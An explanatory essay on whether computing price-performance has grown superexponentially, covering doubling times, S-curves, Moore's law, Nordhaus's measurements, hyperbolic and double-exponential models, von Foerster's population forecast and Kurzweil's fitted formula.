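# Superexponential growth in computing performance: the curves, the feedback loops and the tests

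## Growth rates, doubling times and how computing performance is measured

Superexponential growth is growth whose rate rises over time, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. The best-known claim of such growth concerns computers. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil (2001) plotted how much computing speed $1,000 bought for 49 calculators and computers of the twentieth century. He concluded that it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. In his contribution to Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he called this quantity by its usual name, price-performance, which is computing speed per dollar, adjusted for inflation.

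A forecast can shift by decades depending on whether the doubling time is constant or shrinking. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil projected that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his estimate for one human brain, around 2023, and 10²⁶, the equivalent of ten billion brains, around 2049. His curve fits the roughly 33 doublings between these levels into 26 years. If the doubling time stayed at one year from 2023 onwards, $1,000 would not buy 10²⁶ calculations per second until 2056. At two years per doubling, his pace for the mid-twentieth century, the date would be 2089.

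### Growth rate and doubling time

The growth rate of a quantity is its change per year divided by its present size. If the rate r stays constant, growth is exponential and the doubling time is also constant, at ln 2 / r, or roughly 0.69 / r. The doubling time is about three years at a rate of 23 percent a year, two years at 35 percent, and one year at 69 percent.

These are continuous, or logarithmic, rates, which are lower than the usual year-on-year percentages. Something that doubles in a year has grown by 100 percent year on year, but its logarithmic rate is 69 percent. The main historical study of the subject, *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* by the Yale economist William Nordhaus (2007), uses logarithmic rates throughout. They are convenient because a falling cost per calculation and the matching rise in calculations per dollar get the same figure with opposite signs.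 A price that halves every year, for example, falls at 69 percent.

A small example shows how acceleration can hide. Suppose that $1,000 buys 100 calculations per second at the start, and that the figure then doubles three times, on one of two schedules:

| Calculations per second for $1,000 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant doubling time | year 0 | year 2 | year 4 | year 6 |
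| Shrinking doubling time | year 0 | year 3 | year 5 | year 6 |

Both schedules give eightfold growth in six years, an average of about 41 percent a year, so measuring only the first and last machines would show no difference between them. But if each schedule keeps its latest doubling time for three more years, the first reaches about 2,260 and the second 6,400. A test for superexponential growth therefore needs good data in the middle of the series as well as at its ends.

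Analysts usually draw such series on a logarithmic scale, where equal ratios take up equal distances, so the step from 100 to 200 is as tall as the step from 400 to 800. Exponential growth makes a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. Superexponential growth bends upward, and slowing growth bends downward. The main gridlines usually mark factors of ten (orders of magnitude), each equal to about 3.3 doublings.

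In *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, Muehlhauser and Rieber trace a dispute between Kurzweil and one of his critics, Ilkka Tuomi, to their different uses of the word "exponential". Tuomi meant growth at a constant rate and denied that computing had followed it. Kurzweil used the word far more loosely and thought Tuomi was denying that computers had improved much at all.

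### The S-curve and the generations of machines

A single technology rarely keeps doubling for long. The forecasting textbook chapter *Growth Models* describes the usual course as an S-curve, in which growth starts slowly, becomes rapid and almost exponential, then tapers towards a limit. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare presents Richard Foster's version, which plots performance against effort and attributes the limit to physics, as when the power of the wind limits a sailing ship. The choice of horizontal axis matters because, if a firm keeps increasing its research spending, performance can climb steeply over time while each additional dollar buys less improvement.

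The standard formula for an S-curve is the logistic function, T(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t−τ))), where K is the ceiling, τ is the date at which the technology reaches half of it, and r is the growth rate at the very start. The growth rate at any later moment is r(1 − T/K), which only falls as the technology improves. It has fallen by a tenth when the technology reaches a tenth of its ceiling, by half at the midpoint, and by nearly all of its initial value near the top. A logistic S-curve can therefore look like exponential growth in its early years, but it cannot produce superexponential growth by itself.

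Growth that lasts for many decades, let alone growth that speeds up, has to come from new technologies replacing old ones. *The real cost of sequencing*, a paper on the cost of reading genomes, describes the computer industry's long exponential trends as many S-curves laid over one another. Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, looked for the separate curves in the number of transistors (tiny electronic switches) per square millimetre, using the densest Fairchild or Intel chip of each year from 1959 to 2013. They found six waves. In a typical wave, density rose at least tenfold in about six years and then hardly moved for three years or more. Six logistic curves have eighteen adjustable parameters, which is a lot for a series with one chip a year. Burg and Ausubel used a criterion that penalises extra parameters, but the stop-and-go pattern is probably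 still more reliable than the exact number of waves. The growth rate of the whole series depends on how soon each new curve begins and how high it reaches, neither of which is determined by the S-curve formula.

Computing has gone through six generations of machine since people stopped calculating by hand. The dates are those of the machines in Nordhaus's data:

| Generation | Dates | What does the calculating |
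|---|---|---|
| Mechanical | about 1623–1945 | Gears, wheels and levers |
| Electromechanical | 1902–1950 | Moving parts driven by electricity |
| Relay | 1939–1944 | Switches that an electromagnet opens and closes |
| Vacuum tube | 1942–1961 | Glass tubes that switch a current without moving parts |
| Transistor | 1956–1979 | Separate solid switches of semiconductor |
| Integrated circuit | from 1971 | Many transistors on one chip |

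The last date is for the microprocessor, which puts a whole processor on one chip. Simpler integrated circuits are about a decade older. Kurzweil counts five generations, which he calls paradigms, because he does not list electromechanical machines separately. The generations overlap, with old and new designs sold alongside each other for years.

### Moore's law

Moore's law covers only integrated circuits and describes how many components fit on a chip. Gordon Moore's *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) explains that adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and the package over more of them, but also makes the chip more likely to be faulty, so at any time there is a number of components that gives the lowest cost per component. In 1965 that number was 50. It had been doubling roughly every year, and Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor,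 projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew his trend line through five data points.

Ten years later the projection had held, and Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, broke the growth down by source. Larger chips had contributed a factor of about 20 since 1959 and finer lines a factor of about 32, which together make 640. The remaining factor of 100 or so came from what he called circuit and device cleverness, chiefly less wasted space between components. He expected at most another factor of four from this last source, so he forecast that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade. Intel's *Press Kit* now defines the law this way, as a doubling of transistors every two years with minimal rise in cost.

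Moore's revised forecast, in 1975, gave a doubling time of two years. Many accounts give 18 months, and Nordhaus attributes that figure to the revised forecast, but it came from David House, a colleague of Moore's at Intel, who was talking about the speed of chips. Burg and Ausubel measured the number of transistors per chip and found doubling times of 14 months in the early phase and 25 months in the later one, close to Moore's original and revised forecasts.

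The growth rate in Moore's law thus fell by about half in the 1970s, within the period when, according to Kurzweil, the doubling time of price-performance shrank from two years to one. Both can be true, because Moore's law is about components per chip and price-performance is speed per dollar. So neither the success nor the slowing of Moore's law shows whether price-performance grew superexponentially.

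### Speed per dollar

Kurzweil prefers speed per dollar to transistor counts because it also captures better design, such as pipelining (starting one instruction before the last has finished) and caches (small, fast memories close to the processor). Speed per dollar also suits a claim about a whole century because it applies to machines without transistors. It can diverge from the measures engineers quote for a single component. Muehlhauser and Rieber note that processor clock speed, the number of ticks per second that pace a processor's work, stopped growing exponentially in 2004, while computations per dollar kept rising.

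Measuring price-performance takes as much care with dollars as with speed. At 3 percent inflation, prices rise about nineteenfold in a century, so a series in unadjusted dollars would understate the improvement over that period by more than an order of magnitude. Changes in the inflation rate are a worse problem for detecting acceleration, because unadjusted price-performance would seem to slow down in an inflationary decade and speed up afterwards even if the machines had improved at a steady pace. Kurzweil's 2001 chart uses constant dollars, but Muehlhauser and Rieber could not establish whether a 2012 version does.

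Even an adjusted series depends on the measure used to adjust it. Nordhaus compares the cost of computing with both the general price level and wages. The total gain since hand calculation is about ten times larger when measured against wages, because wages rose faster than prices. He also has to estimate what each machine costs to use. He charges interest and depreciation at 10 percent a year each, spreads the sum over 2,000 hours of work a year, and adds running costs.

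### From the clerk to the chip

No single task is suitable for comparing every machine of the past century, because a 1909 adding machine could not play chess and people don't buy modern processors to add up ledgers. Nordhaus uses a person calculating with pencil and paper as his baseline. Someone who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80 seconds has one unit of computer power.

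Nordhaus compares the first machines by how long they took to add. Burroughs, which sold adding machines, reported in 1909 that a clerk who needed nine minutes to list and add a column of figures by hand could do it in a minute and a half on its machine, a sixfold gain. The operator's skill mattered as much as the device. In a 1946 contest in Tokyo, an abacus champion beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator at addition, 75 seconds to 120. Nordhaus estimates that the champion was about four and a half times as fast as someone calculating by hand, but judges from Japanese licensing examinations that an abacus user of the lowest grade was only about 10 percent faster. Many early machines could not multiply, so he assumes that their users multiplied by repeated addition.

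Electronic computers need a broader yardstick. One that Nordhaus uses comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec:

computer power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length / 2] / [(7 × addition time + multiplication time) / 8]

A word is the group of binary digits that the machine handles at once. The top line is an estimate of how much information each operation processes, and the bottom line is the average time per operation, assuming seven additions to every multiplication. For machines from the Second World War to about 1975, Nordhaus relies mainly on a similar index by Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation, who included the time for input and output and calibrated his formula against the performance of real machines. For later computers he uses benchmarks, which are standard sets of programs that testers run and time. One widely used set, SPEC2000, includes file compression, chess and simulations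 in nuclear physics.

Chaining joins these measures into one series. If a machine is 50 times as fast as a clerk by the old measure, and a newer benchmark rates a second machine at 20 times the first, the second machine scores 1,000, even though no clerk took the newer benchmark. This requires a machine with a score on both measures. The industry conventionally treats the VAX 11-780 minicomputer as performing one million instructions per second. On Nordhaus's scale, it equals about 150 million clerks.

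Errors can build up along such a chain, so Nordhaus checked it against direct timings of arithmetic. On a 1.7 GHz Dell personal computer, his colleague Ray Fair ran a trillion additions of five-digit numbers in 315 seconds and 100 billion multiplications in 60 seconds. By Moravec's formula, that is 470 billion times the speed of hand calculation, compared with 410 billion in the chained index. The two figures are close for a range of eleven orders of magnitude. But the check compares only the two ends of the chain, so, as with the two schedules above, it cannot show when the growth took place.

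The earliest data are the least reliable. Nordhaus found 32 technologies from before 1940 and considers the price and performance data reasonably reliable for 12 of them. Estimates for the same early machine differ by as much as a factor of three. An error of that size at one end of a forty-year period changes the estimated growth rate by nearly three percentage points a year. That is small compared with the 23 percent a year that corresponds to a three-year doubling time, but large if the true rate was only a few percent.

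Recent benchmarks also give different growth rates. Between 1992 and 2002, the speed of personal computers per constant dollar grew by 52 percent a year on the WorldBench test and by 62 percent on Nordhaus's own measure, which correspond to doubling times of 16 and 13 months, although the two samples contained different machines. A discrepancy of that size does not undermine a claim that the doubling time has fallen from two years to one, but it is too large to support a claim that it has shortened by a month or two.

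## How exponential, double exponential and hyperbolic curves differ, and which of them has a knee

Several formulas fit a shrinking doubling time, and they give very different forecasts. Computing performance stays finite at every date if it follows a double exponential curve, but becomes infinite in a particular year if it follows a hyperbolic one. Which formula applies depends on how strongly performance contributes to its own growth.

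### The feedback exponent

One equation covers most of the cases:

dW/dt = k·W^a

W is the level of whatever is growing, such as computing power or technical knowledge, dW/dt is the amount it gains per year, k is a positive constant, and the power a is the feedback exponent. Kurzweil gives the same equation, without the k, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*. For computing, an exponent above 1 would mean that doubling computing power more than doubles the amount it gains each year.

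Dividing both sides by W gives the growth rate, k·W^(a−1). If a is 1, the growth rate is always k, so growth is exponential. If a is below 1, the growth rate falls as W rises. With a = 1/2, for example, a hundredfold increase in W cuts the growth rate to a tenth. If a is above 1, the growth rate rises with W, and with a = 2 it doubles whenever W doubles.

To find the level at each date, put everything that contains W on one side, which gives W^(−a) dW = k dt, and integrate from a starting level W₀ in year 0. For every a except 1, the result is

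W^(1−a) = W₀^(1−a) + (1−a)·k·t

When a is below 1, the right-hand side grows steadily, so W rises as a power of time. An exponent of 0 gives the straight line W₀ + kt, and an exponent of 1/2 gives the parabola (√W₀ + kt/2)². Unlike the logistic S-curve, neither curve has a ceiling, but on both, each doubling takes longer than the last. When a equals 1, the integral is a logarithm, so the solution is the exponential W₀·e^(kt).

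When a is above 1, the power 1−a is negative, and the solution is easier to read as

1/W^(a−1) = 1/W₀^(a−1) − (a−1)·k·t

The right-hand side now shrinks by the same amount every year, so it reaches zero after a finite time, and at that moment W is infinite. If g₀ is the growth rate at the start, this happens after T = 1/((a−1)·g₀) years. The curve up to that point is a hyperbola in the broad sense:

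W = W₀·(1 − t/T)^(−1/(a−1))

Knowing only that a growth formula reaches infinity in a finite time tells us very little, because every feedback exponent above 1 has that result. If W starts out growing at 10 percent a year, it becomes infinite in 10 years with an exponent of 2, in 20 years with 1.5, in a century with 1.1 and in a thousand years with 1.01. With an exponent of 1.01, W must grow a thousandfold before its growth rate rises by 7 percent, from 10 to about 10.7 percent a year, and nobody could distinguish that from exponential growth in real data.

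The date T is a finite-time singularity, which is a property of the formula and not a forecast of an event. No physical quantity can be infinite, so the formula must fail before T. The term is easily confused with the technological Singularity, the period of runaway change that Kurzweil and others expect. According to Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the writer Vernor Vinge took the term from mathematics, where it applies when a growth rate goes to infinity. But in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) says he has in mind the event horizon of a black hole, beyond which an outside observer can hardly see, and that infinity is not relevant.

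### The double exponential

Kurzweil's preferred curve has no singularity in the mathematical sense. In a double exponential the growth rate itself grows exponentially, as g₀·e^(ct), where c is the rate at which the growth rate rises. Adding up this growth from year 0 gives

W = W₀·exp[(g₀/c)·(e^(ct) − 1)]

This is enormous for large t but finite at every date.

The two kinds of superexponential growth differ most clearly in their doubling times. In a double exponential, the doubling time halves at fixed intervals but never reaches zero. For example, it might fall from four years to two over four decades, then from two years to one over the next four decades. In a hyperbola, the doubling time is 0.69·(a−1)·(T−t). This is proportional to the time left before T, so it falls linearly to zero at T.

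When the exponent is 2, each doubling on the hyperbola takes half the time left before the curve becomes infinite. If 40 years remain, W doubles in 20 years, then in 10, then in 5, and an unlimited number of doublings fits into the 40 years. A double exponential has a finite growth rate in every year, so each year contains only a finite number of doublings.

The double exponential is not in the family dW/dt = k·W^a, but it can also be written as a feedback equation. Its growth rate is g₀ + c·ln(W/W₀), so every tenfold increase in W adds the same amount to the growth rate, whereas in a hyperbola it multiplies the growth rate by the same factor. The double exponential therefore has weaker feedback than any exponent a above 1 would give. Kurzweil writes this case as dW/dt = W + W·ln W.

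Determining whether feedback produced the curve requires evidence about causes, not just the curve itself. The growth rate could follow exactly the same path if it depended on the date instead, for instance because investors put in more money each year for reasons unrelated to progress.

Kurzweil chooses the double exponential over the hyperbola for two reasons. He thinks it matches the historical trends, which data can test, and he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine when matter and energy are apparently finite. The second reason is weaker than it looks, because a double exponential also passes any finite limit, only later. Finite resources therefore count against extending either curve very far.

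### Three curves from the same start

Suppose three quantities start at 1 with a doubling time of four years, a growth rate of 17.3 percent. The first keeps that rate. The second follows a double exponential and the third a hyperbola, and the growth rate of each has doubled by year 40.

These facts determine both curves. The double exponential's growth rate doubles every 40 years, so its formula is exp[10·(2^(t/40) − 1)]. The hyperbola's growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left before the singularity. Its rate has doubled by year 40, so half the time has gone by then and the singularity is in year 80. Its formula is (1 − t/80)^(−13.86), and its feedback exponent is only 1.07.

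The table shows the level in each year, with the doubling time at that moment in brackets.

| Year | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (4 years) | 1 (4 years) | 1 (4 years) |
| 20 | 32 (4 years) | 63 (2.8 years) | 54 (3 years) |
| 40 | 1,024 (4 years) | 22,000 (2 years) | 14,900 (2 years) |
| 60 | 33,000 (4 years) | 87 million (1.4 years) | 220 million (1 year) |
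| 70 | 185,000 (4 years) | 18 billion (1.2 years) | 3.3 trillion (6 months) |
| 80 | 1 million (4 years) | 10.7 trillion (1 year) | infinite (zero) |

Over the first 40 years the two superexponential curves never differ by more than a factor of 1.5, which is less than the disagreement between estimates for some early calculating machines. Even 60 years of data might not be enough to choose between them, because by then the hyperbola has overtaken the double exponential but is only about two and a half times as high. Ten years later it is 180 times as high, and ten years after that it is infinite. A good fit to past data is therefore very little help in choosing between the curves, even though the forecast depends almost entirely on which one is chosen.

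Acceleration itself is easier to detect, but not by as much as the table suggests. The table's exponential is one-fourteenth of the hyperbola in year 40 because both start with the same doubling time, which an analyst with real data would not know. A fairer comparison is with an exponential that passes through both ends of the accelerating series. The double exponential grows from 1 to 22,000 in 40 years. An exponential with the same endpoints reaches 148 in year 20, when the double exponential is at 63. A growth rate that doubles over 40 years therefore puts the middle of the series only a factor of 2.4 below the exponential. Averaging over many machines makes a gap of that size visible, as long as the errors in a given period are not all in the same direction.

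### The knee of the curve

Kurzweil often describes exponential growth as having a turning point. In a panel talk printed in *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), he said that nothing seems to happen at first and then there is "a veritable explosion as you reach what I call the knee of the curve". He thought that many fields were reaching it at the time.

Many growth charts have this flat-then-steep shape, informally called a J-curve. All three curves in the table look like a J on an ordinary vertical axis, so the name does not identify a formula. The question is whether the date of the bend depends on the growth itself or on how the chart is drawn.

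For an exponential it is a fact about the chart. Let D be the doubling time, so that W = W₀·2^(t/D), and move the whole curve s years earlier:

W₀·2^((t+s)/D) = 2^(s/D) · W₀·2^(t/D)

Shifting an exponential curve in time multiplies every value by the same number, and so does changing the units on the vertical axis. A change of scale can therefore move any bend that a reader sees in the curve to any other date.

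On a chart whose vertical axis ends at 1,000, a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every two years reaches the top in year 20. Its curve starts to rise visibly at about a sixteenth of the chart's height, which it reaches in year 12. If the axis ends at a million instead, the visible rise starts in year 32 and the curve reaches the top in year 40. Both happen 20 years later because a thousandfold increase takes ten doublings. Year 20, where the first chart's curve was steepest, is only a thousandth of the way up the second chart, and the curve there looks flat.

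If the knee is defined as the point where the curve bends most sharply, an exponential has one, but its position depends on the scale of the chart. It falls where the slope is about 0.71, measured in centimetres of height per centimetre of width, so it moves to a different date if the chart's designer changes how many calculations per second fit into a centimetre.

Critics have made this objection since *The Singularity Is Near* appeared. The blog post *singularity is near* (September 2005) points out that the knee of an exponential always appears near the right-hand edge of the chart, so people at any date will think it has just occurred. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, by the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis (2012), notes that the apparent knee moves later as the chart's vertical scale increases and earlier as it decreases. An exponential plotted on a logarithmic vertical axis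 has no bend.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly extends the argument to the Singularity in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*. He argues that if the Singularity is where the curve looks vertical, it will always seem about to happen. He reproduces charts by Philip Winston in which, after ten more years of growth, the part that used to look vertical looks flat and a new part at the edge looks vertical. Kelly limits his argument to exponential growth, where it is sound. It does not apply to a hyperbola, whose singularity stays at the same date no matter when someone draws the chart.

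A double exponential has no knee either, although it bends upward even on a logarithmic axis. Its logarithm is an ordinary exponential plus a constant, so the position of the apparent bend depends on the range of the axis, just as it does for an ordinary exponential on a linear axis. In the example above, doubling the number of orders of magnitude on the logarithmic axis moves the apparent bend about 40 years later. The curve's natural interval is the 40 years in which its growth rate doubles, but that interval doesn't single out any date as a knee.

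The only special date on a hyperbola is the singularity at its end. With a feedback exponent of 2, stretching the time axis tenfold and compressing the vertical axis tenfold makes a chart of the last four years before the singularity look exactly like a chart of the last 40. Any earlier knee again depends on the axes, but changing the units on the vertical axis cannot move the singularity.

A piecewise exponential, which has two or more exponential stretches with different growth rates, is the only superexponential curve here with a real knee before the end. Suppose a quantity doubles every four years until year 22 and every two years from then on. Its growth rate jumps in year 22 however the curve is plotted, and on a logarithmic axis the jump appears as a corner between two straight lines. The curve reaches 23,000 in year 40, almost the same as the double exponential in the table, and stays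 within a factor of 2.3 of it until then. By year 80, however, it has reached only 24 billion, while the double exponential has reached 10.7 trillion, because the piecewise curve's growth rate stops rising after the break.

### Two attempts to give the knee a meaning

Modis proposes redefining Kurzweil's knee as the stage at which growth still looks exponential but already seriously affects society. In his view, no exponential lasts, because each is the early part of an S-curve, and a point on an S-curve has a definite position relative to the ceiling.

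Modis sets the upper limit for the knee at about 13 percent of the ceiling, where the corresponding exponential is 15 percent above the S-curve. He thinks most people would notice that difference. He suggests about 10 percent for the lower limit, by analogy with a tree seedling that is still small enough for a rabbit to eat. His examples cover a slightly wider range. He places the knee of American oil production in the early 1930s, when cars had replaced almost all horses in personal transport and cumulative production was about 7 percent of its eventual ceiling. He concludes that a process at its knee can grow only by a further factor of seven to fourteen, or at most four doublings.

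This defines the knee, but nobody can apply the definition in advance, because calculating the percentages requires knowing the height of the ceiling. The conclusion also covers only one S-curve at a time. Modis (2011), in *There Will Be No Singularity*, accepts that a new S-curve can begin where an old one ends, but argues that slow periods lie between them. Those pauses do little to limit total growth. Six tenfold waves, roughly what Burg and Ausubel found in chip density, make a millionfold increase, even if no wave had more than Modis's fourteenfold growth left at its knee.

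Kurzweil gives a better defence in his reply to Kelly. He concedes that an exponential "looks the same everywhere" mathematically, but argues that its consequences vary along the curve. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 to 80,000 connected computers in a few years, only a few thousand scientists took an interest. Ten years later, growth at the same rate took the network from 10 million to 80 million computers and changed the world.

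In this defence, the knee is a threshold on the vertical axis, the level at which a technology becomes useful for something new. That level depends on factors outside the curve, so redrawing the chart does not change the date at which the curve crosses it. The idea is sound, and it does not require exponential growth, because a straight line can cross a threshold too.

But a threshold of usefulness is only as precise as the estimate of its level. For the computing power of a human brain, Kurzweil's reply to Kelly gives a range from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ calculations per second. His appendix adds that a simulation with the details of individual nerve cells would need about 10¹⁹. If price-performance doubles every year, going from the lowest figure to the highest takes about 17 years. A sudden change in people's lives is also not evidence that the technology sped up. In the Arpanet example, the doubling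 time was one year both before and after the network mattered.

### World population, a hyperbola that failed

World population offers a rare chance to observe a hyperbolic law as its end date approaches. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his University of Illinois colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population covering about 2,000 years. The curve became infinite at 2026.87, or mid-November 2026, plus or minus 5.5 years, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*. They named Friday the 13th, von Foerster's birthday, as the day. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) regards that choice as a joke.

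Their formula for the number of people in year t was

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The power of 0.99 corresponds to a feedback exponent of 2.01, so the growth rate was almost exactly proportional to the number of people. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that because people communicate, a larger population is better at working together and so better at overcoming the obstacles to further growth. Fruit flies in a jar, by contrast, compete for food, and crowding slows their growth until the population levels off.

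With an exponent so close to 2, each doubling should have taken about half the remaining time. From 1960, the population should have doubled by about 1993, again by 2010 and again by 2018. The first doubling happened roughly on time, and for a while the formula forecast population very well. UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* reports the historian Alan MacEachern's view that the formula did better than most demographers in the 1970s and 1980s.

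World population growth had stopped following the curve long before. The growth rate peaked at about 2.3 percent a year in 1963, three years after the paper appeared, according to IBTimes UK. Other estimates put the peak as late as 1970. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science (*In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, 2026) that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right".

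The number of people took another three decades to fall behind the formula. IBTimes UK dates this to around 1993, while Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds the population still ahead of schedule at the halfway point in 1994. The two accounts differ only slightly. The delay was long because the population first had to lose its lead, which was still growing in 1963, when the formula required growth of only 1.6 percent a year and the actual rate was 2.3 percent. The formula's growth rate then kept rising while the actual rate fell. By 2010 the formula required growth of 5.9 percent a year, and *Evidence for super-exponentially accelerating atmospheric carbon dioxide growth* (2011) put the actual figure at about 1 percent.

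For some 30 years, the formula gave good forecasts of the population even though the acceleration behind it had stopped, so checking it against the head count would not have revealed the failure. A feedback equation is a claim about growth rates, so it should be tested against growth rates. The same is true of a computing forecast, even while performance is still close to the predicted level.

From the 1990s the gap between the formula and the actual population widened quickly. For the middle of 2023 the formula gives about 54 billion people, while the World Bank figure that Yakovenko uses is 8.062 billion. For October 2026, a month before the end date, the formula gives two trillion, while Popular Science put the population at around 8.3 billion.

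Population growth slowed without food or space running out. People had fewer children as contraception became easier to get, more women received an education and took jobs, and families moved to cities. The global birth rate is now less than half its 1960 level, which is close to what von Foerster and his colleagues had recommended to avoid the outcome they predicted. Their argument about cooperation may have been right about food and medicine, but a hyperbolic formula needs every link in the feedback loop to hold, and they wrongly assumed that better means of supporting children would always lead to more of them.

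Later work also showed that the data did not fix the end date well. Johansen and Sornette moved it to 2052, plus or minus ten years, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population, economic and financial indices*. They had also tried three fixed dates. Yakovenko reports that, in place of von Foerster's power of 0.99, a singularity in 2030 needed 0.88, one in 2040 needed 1.01 and one in 2050 needed 1.14. The physics blog post *End of the world in 2026?* gets a reasonable fit with a singularity around 2100 and a power of 1.17. These powers correspond to feedback exponents between 2.14 and 1.85, so a modest change in the exponent moves the end date by 70 years. Von Foerster's margin of 5.5 years did not include uncertainty about the formula itself.

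Johansen and Sornette interpret a finite-time singularity as the sign of an abrupt change to a new regime, and they expect the real curve to round off some decades before the date when the hyperbola becomes infinite. They therefore don't treat the slowdown as a refutation. Growth can't follow a hyperbola all the way to that date, but on their interpretation almost any departure from the curve counts as confirmation, and the theory offers little basis for predicting when the departure will come or what will follow it.

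Yakovenko tests the law more transparently by plotting 1/N instead of N. For a feedback exponent of 2, 1/N falls in a straight line to zero at the singularity, so the graph can be drawn without first guessing the end date. With data from 10,000 BCE to 2023, the line is straight only between about 1700 and 2000. Before 1700 the population followed a slower curve, and around that date the number of people added per year quadrupled relative to the old trend. Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. The population therefore went through two growth regimes rather than following the single law that was supposed to have held for two millennia.

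After 2000 the points turn away from the line before it reaches zero. Yakovenko fits this turn with a new curve that peaks at 8.23 billion people in 2030 and then declines. The new curve already looks doubtful, because Popular Science puts the 2026 population at 8.3 billion, which is above the curve's peak. Part of the gap may arise because Yakovenko fits World Bank figures, which are slightly lower than those of the United Nations. The UN projected in 2024 that the population would grow until the mid-2080s and peak at about 10.3 billion.

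## Kurzweil's data and the curve he fitted to them

Kurzweil fitted his curve to data on 49 machines, compared with the 24 estimates von Foerster used for his population curve. In a talk printed in *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), Kurzweil recalled that he put the computers on a logarithmic chart expecting a straight line, which would have meant a constant growth rate, but got "another exponential". The chart had first appeared in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999).

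Before Kurzweil, Moravec had already followed the trend back beyond the chip, plotting computing power per dollar for mechanical calculators and early computers in *Mind Children* (1988). Anyone comparing such series has to check whether they share Moravec's data. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* notes that a series by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom apparently does not.

By 2000 Kurzweil had been forecasting from his model for about twenty years. In the talk he mentions an early success, his calculation in the 1980s that a computer would become world chess champion in 1998. One did in 1997. But the forecast covered only about ten years, which is too short a period to test for acceleration.

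### The machines on the chart

The chart in Kurzweil's 2001 essay covers the whole twentieth century. It starts with the calculating devices used in the 1890 US census and ends with the personal computer on which he dictated the essay. It also includes a relay machine from Britain's wartime codebreaking and the vacuum-tube computer that CBS used to predict Eisenhower's election.

Kurzweil describes the 49 machines only as famous, whereas the chart in his 2024 book shows the best price-performance achieved. A famous machine may have been poor value because its builders wanted speed or needed it for a war. If the early points are famous machines and the later ones are those with the best price-performance of their time, growth between them looks faster than it was.

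The notes to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) give sources for the book's chart *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century*. Many are online chronologies of computing, and others include a 1996 article in *BYTE* magazine and a 1961 history of the US Army's early computers. Chronologies are good for dates, but calculating price-performance also requires a price, a speed and a decision about what counts as one calculation.

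Kurzweil's *How to Create a Mind* (2012) charts a series running from 1900 to 2010. Muehlhauser and Rieber, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), could not find its data sources, so they could not check it. They instead used a data set that Koh and Magee published in 2006 and added newer processors from hardware review sites. Their inflation-adjusted series kept growing exponentially, so they had no reason to think Kurzweil's chart was wrong.

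A more serious problem is that the 2001 essay changes the kind of calculation it counts. From 2000 onwards, Kurzweil's figures assume the kind that a neural network performs, which he expected to dominate eventually. He estimated that it costs at most a hundredth as much as an ordinary calculation on a Pentium processor. A factor of 100 is 6.6 doublings. If ordinary price-performance doubles ten times in a decade, switching to the cheaper kind of calculation during that decade raises the apparent number of doublings to almost 17 and cuts the apparent doubling time from twelve months to about seven. Chaining, as in Nordhaus's index, would avoid the jump.

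### The formula and its doubling times

The formula in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* had already appeared in the 2001 essay, where a spreadsheet reference, A13, still stands in place of the year:

S = 10^(6.00 · (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. In 1900 the inner exponent is 0, so the bracketed ratio contributes a factor of 1 and S is 10^(6 − 11), or 10⁻⁵. At that rate, one calculation takes about 28 hours. In 2000 the inner exponent is 1, the two 6.00s cancel, and S is 10^(20.4 − 11) = 10^9.4, or about 2.5 billion. In 2023 the inner exponent is 1.23. The ratio, 3.4, raised to that power is 4.505, so S is 10^(6 × 4.505 − 11) = 10^16.03, just above Kurzweil's estimate of 10¹⁶ for a human brain.

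Three constants determine the curve. The −11 is a floor that the logarithm of S approaches in the distant past. The 6.00 and the 20.40 are the heights above that floor in 1900 and 2000, in orders of magnitude. Their ratio, 3.4, is the factor by which the growth rate rises in a century. The curve is an ordinary double exponential whose growth rate is 17 percent a year in 1900 and doubles every 57 years.

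To get the doubling time, let x be the number of centuries since 1900. The logarithm of S (to base 10) then rises each year by

6.00 · ln(3.4)/100 · 3.4^x = 0.0734 · 3.4^x

A doubling adds 0.301 to the logarithm, so the doubling time is 0.301 divided by this amount, or 4.10/3.4^x years.

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1925 | 0.0014 | 3.0 years |
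| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 1975 | 10,500 | 1.6 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 11 months |
| 2049 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 8 months |

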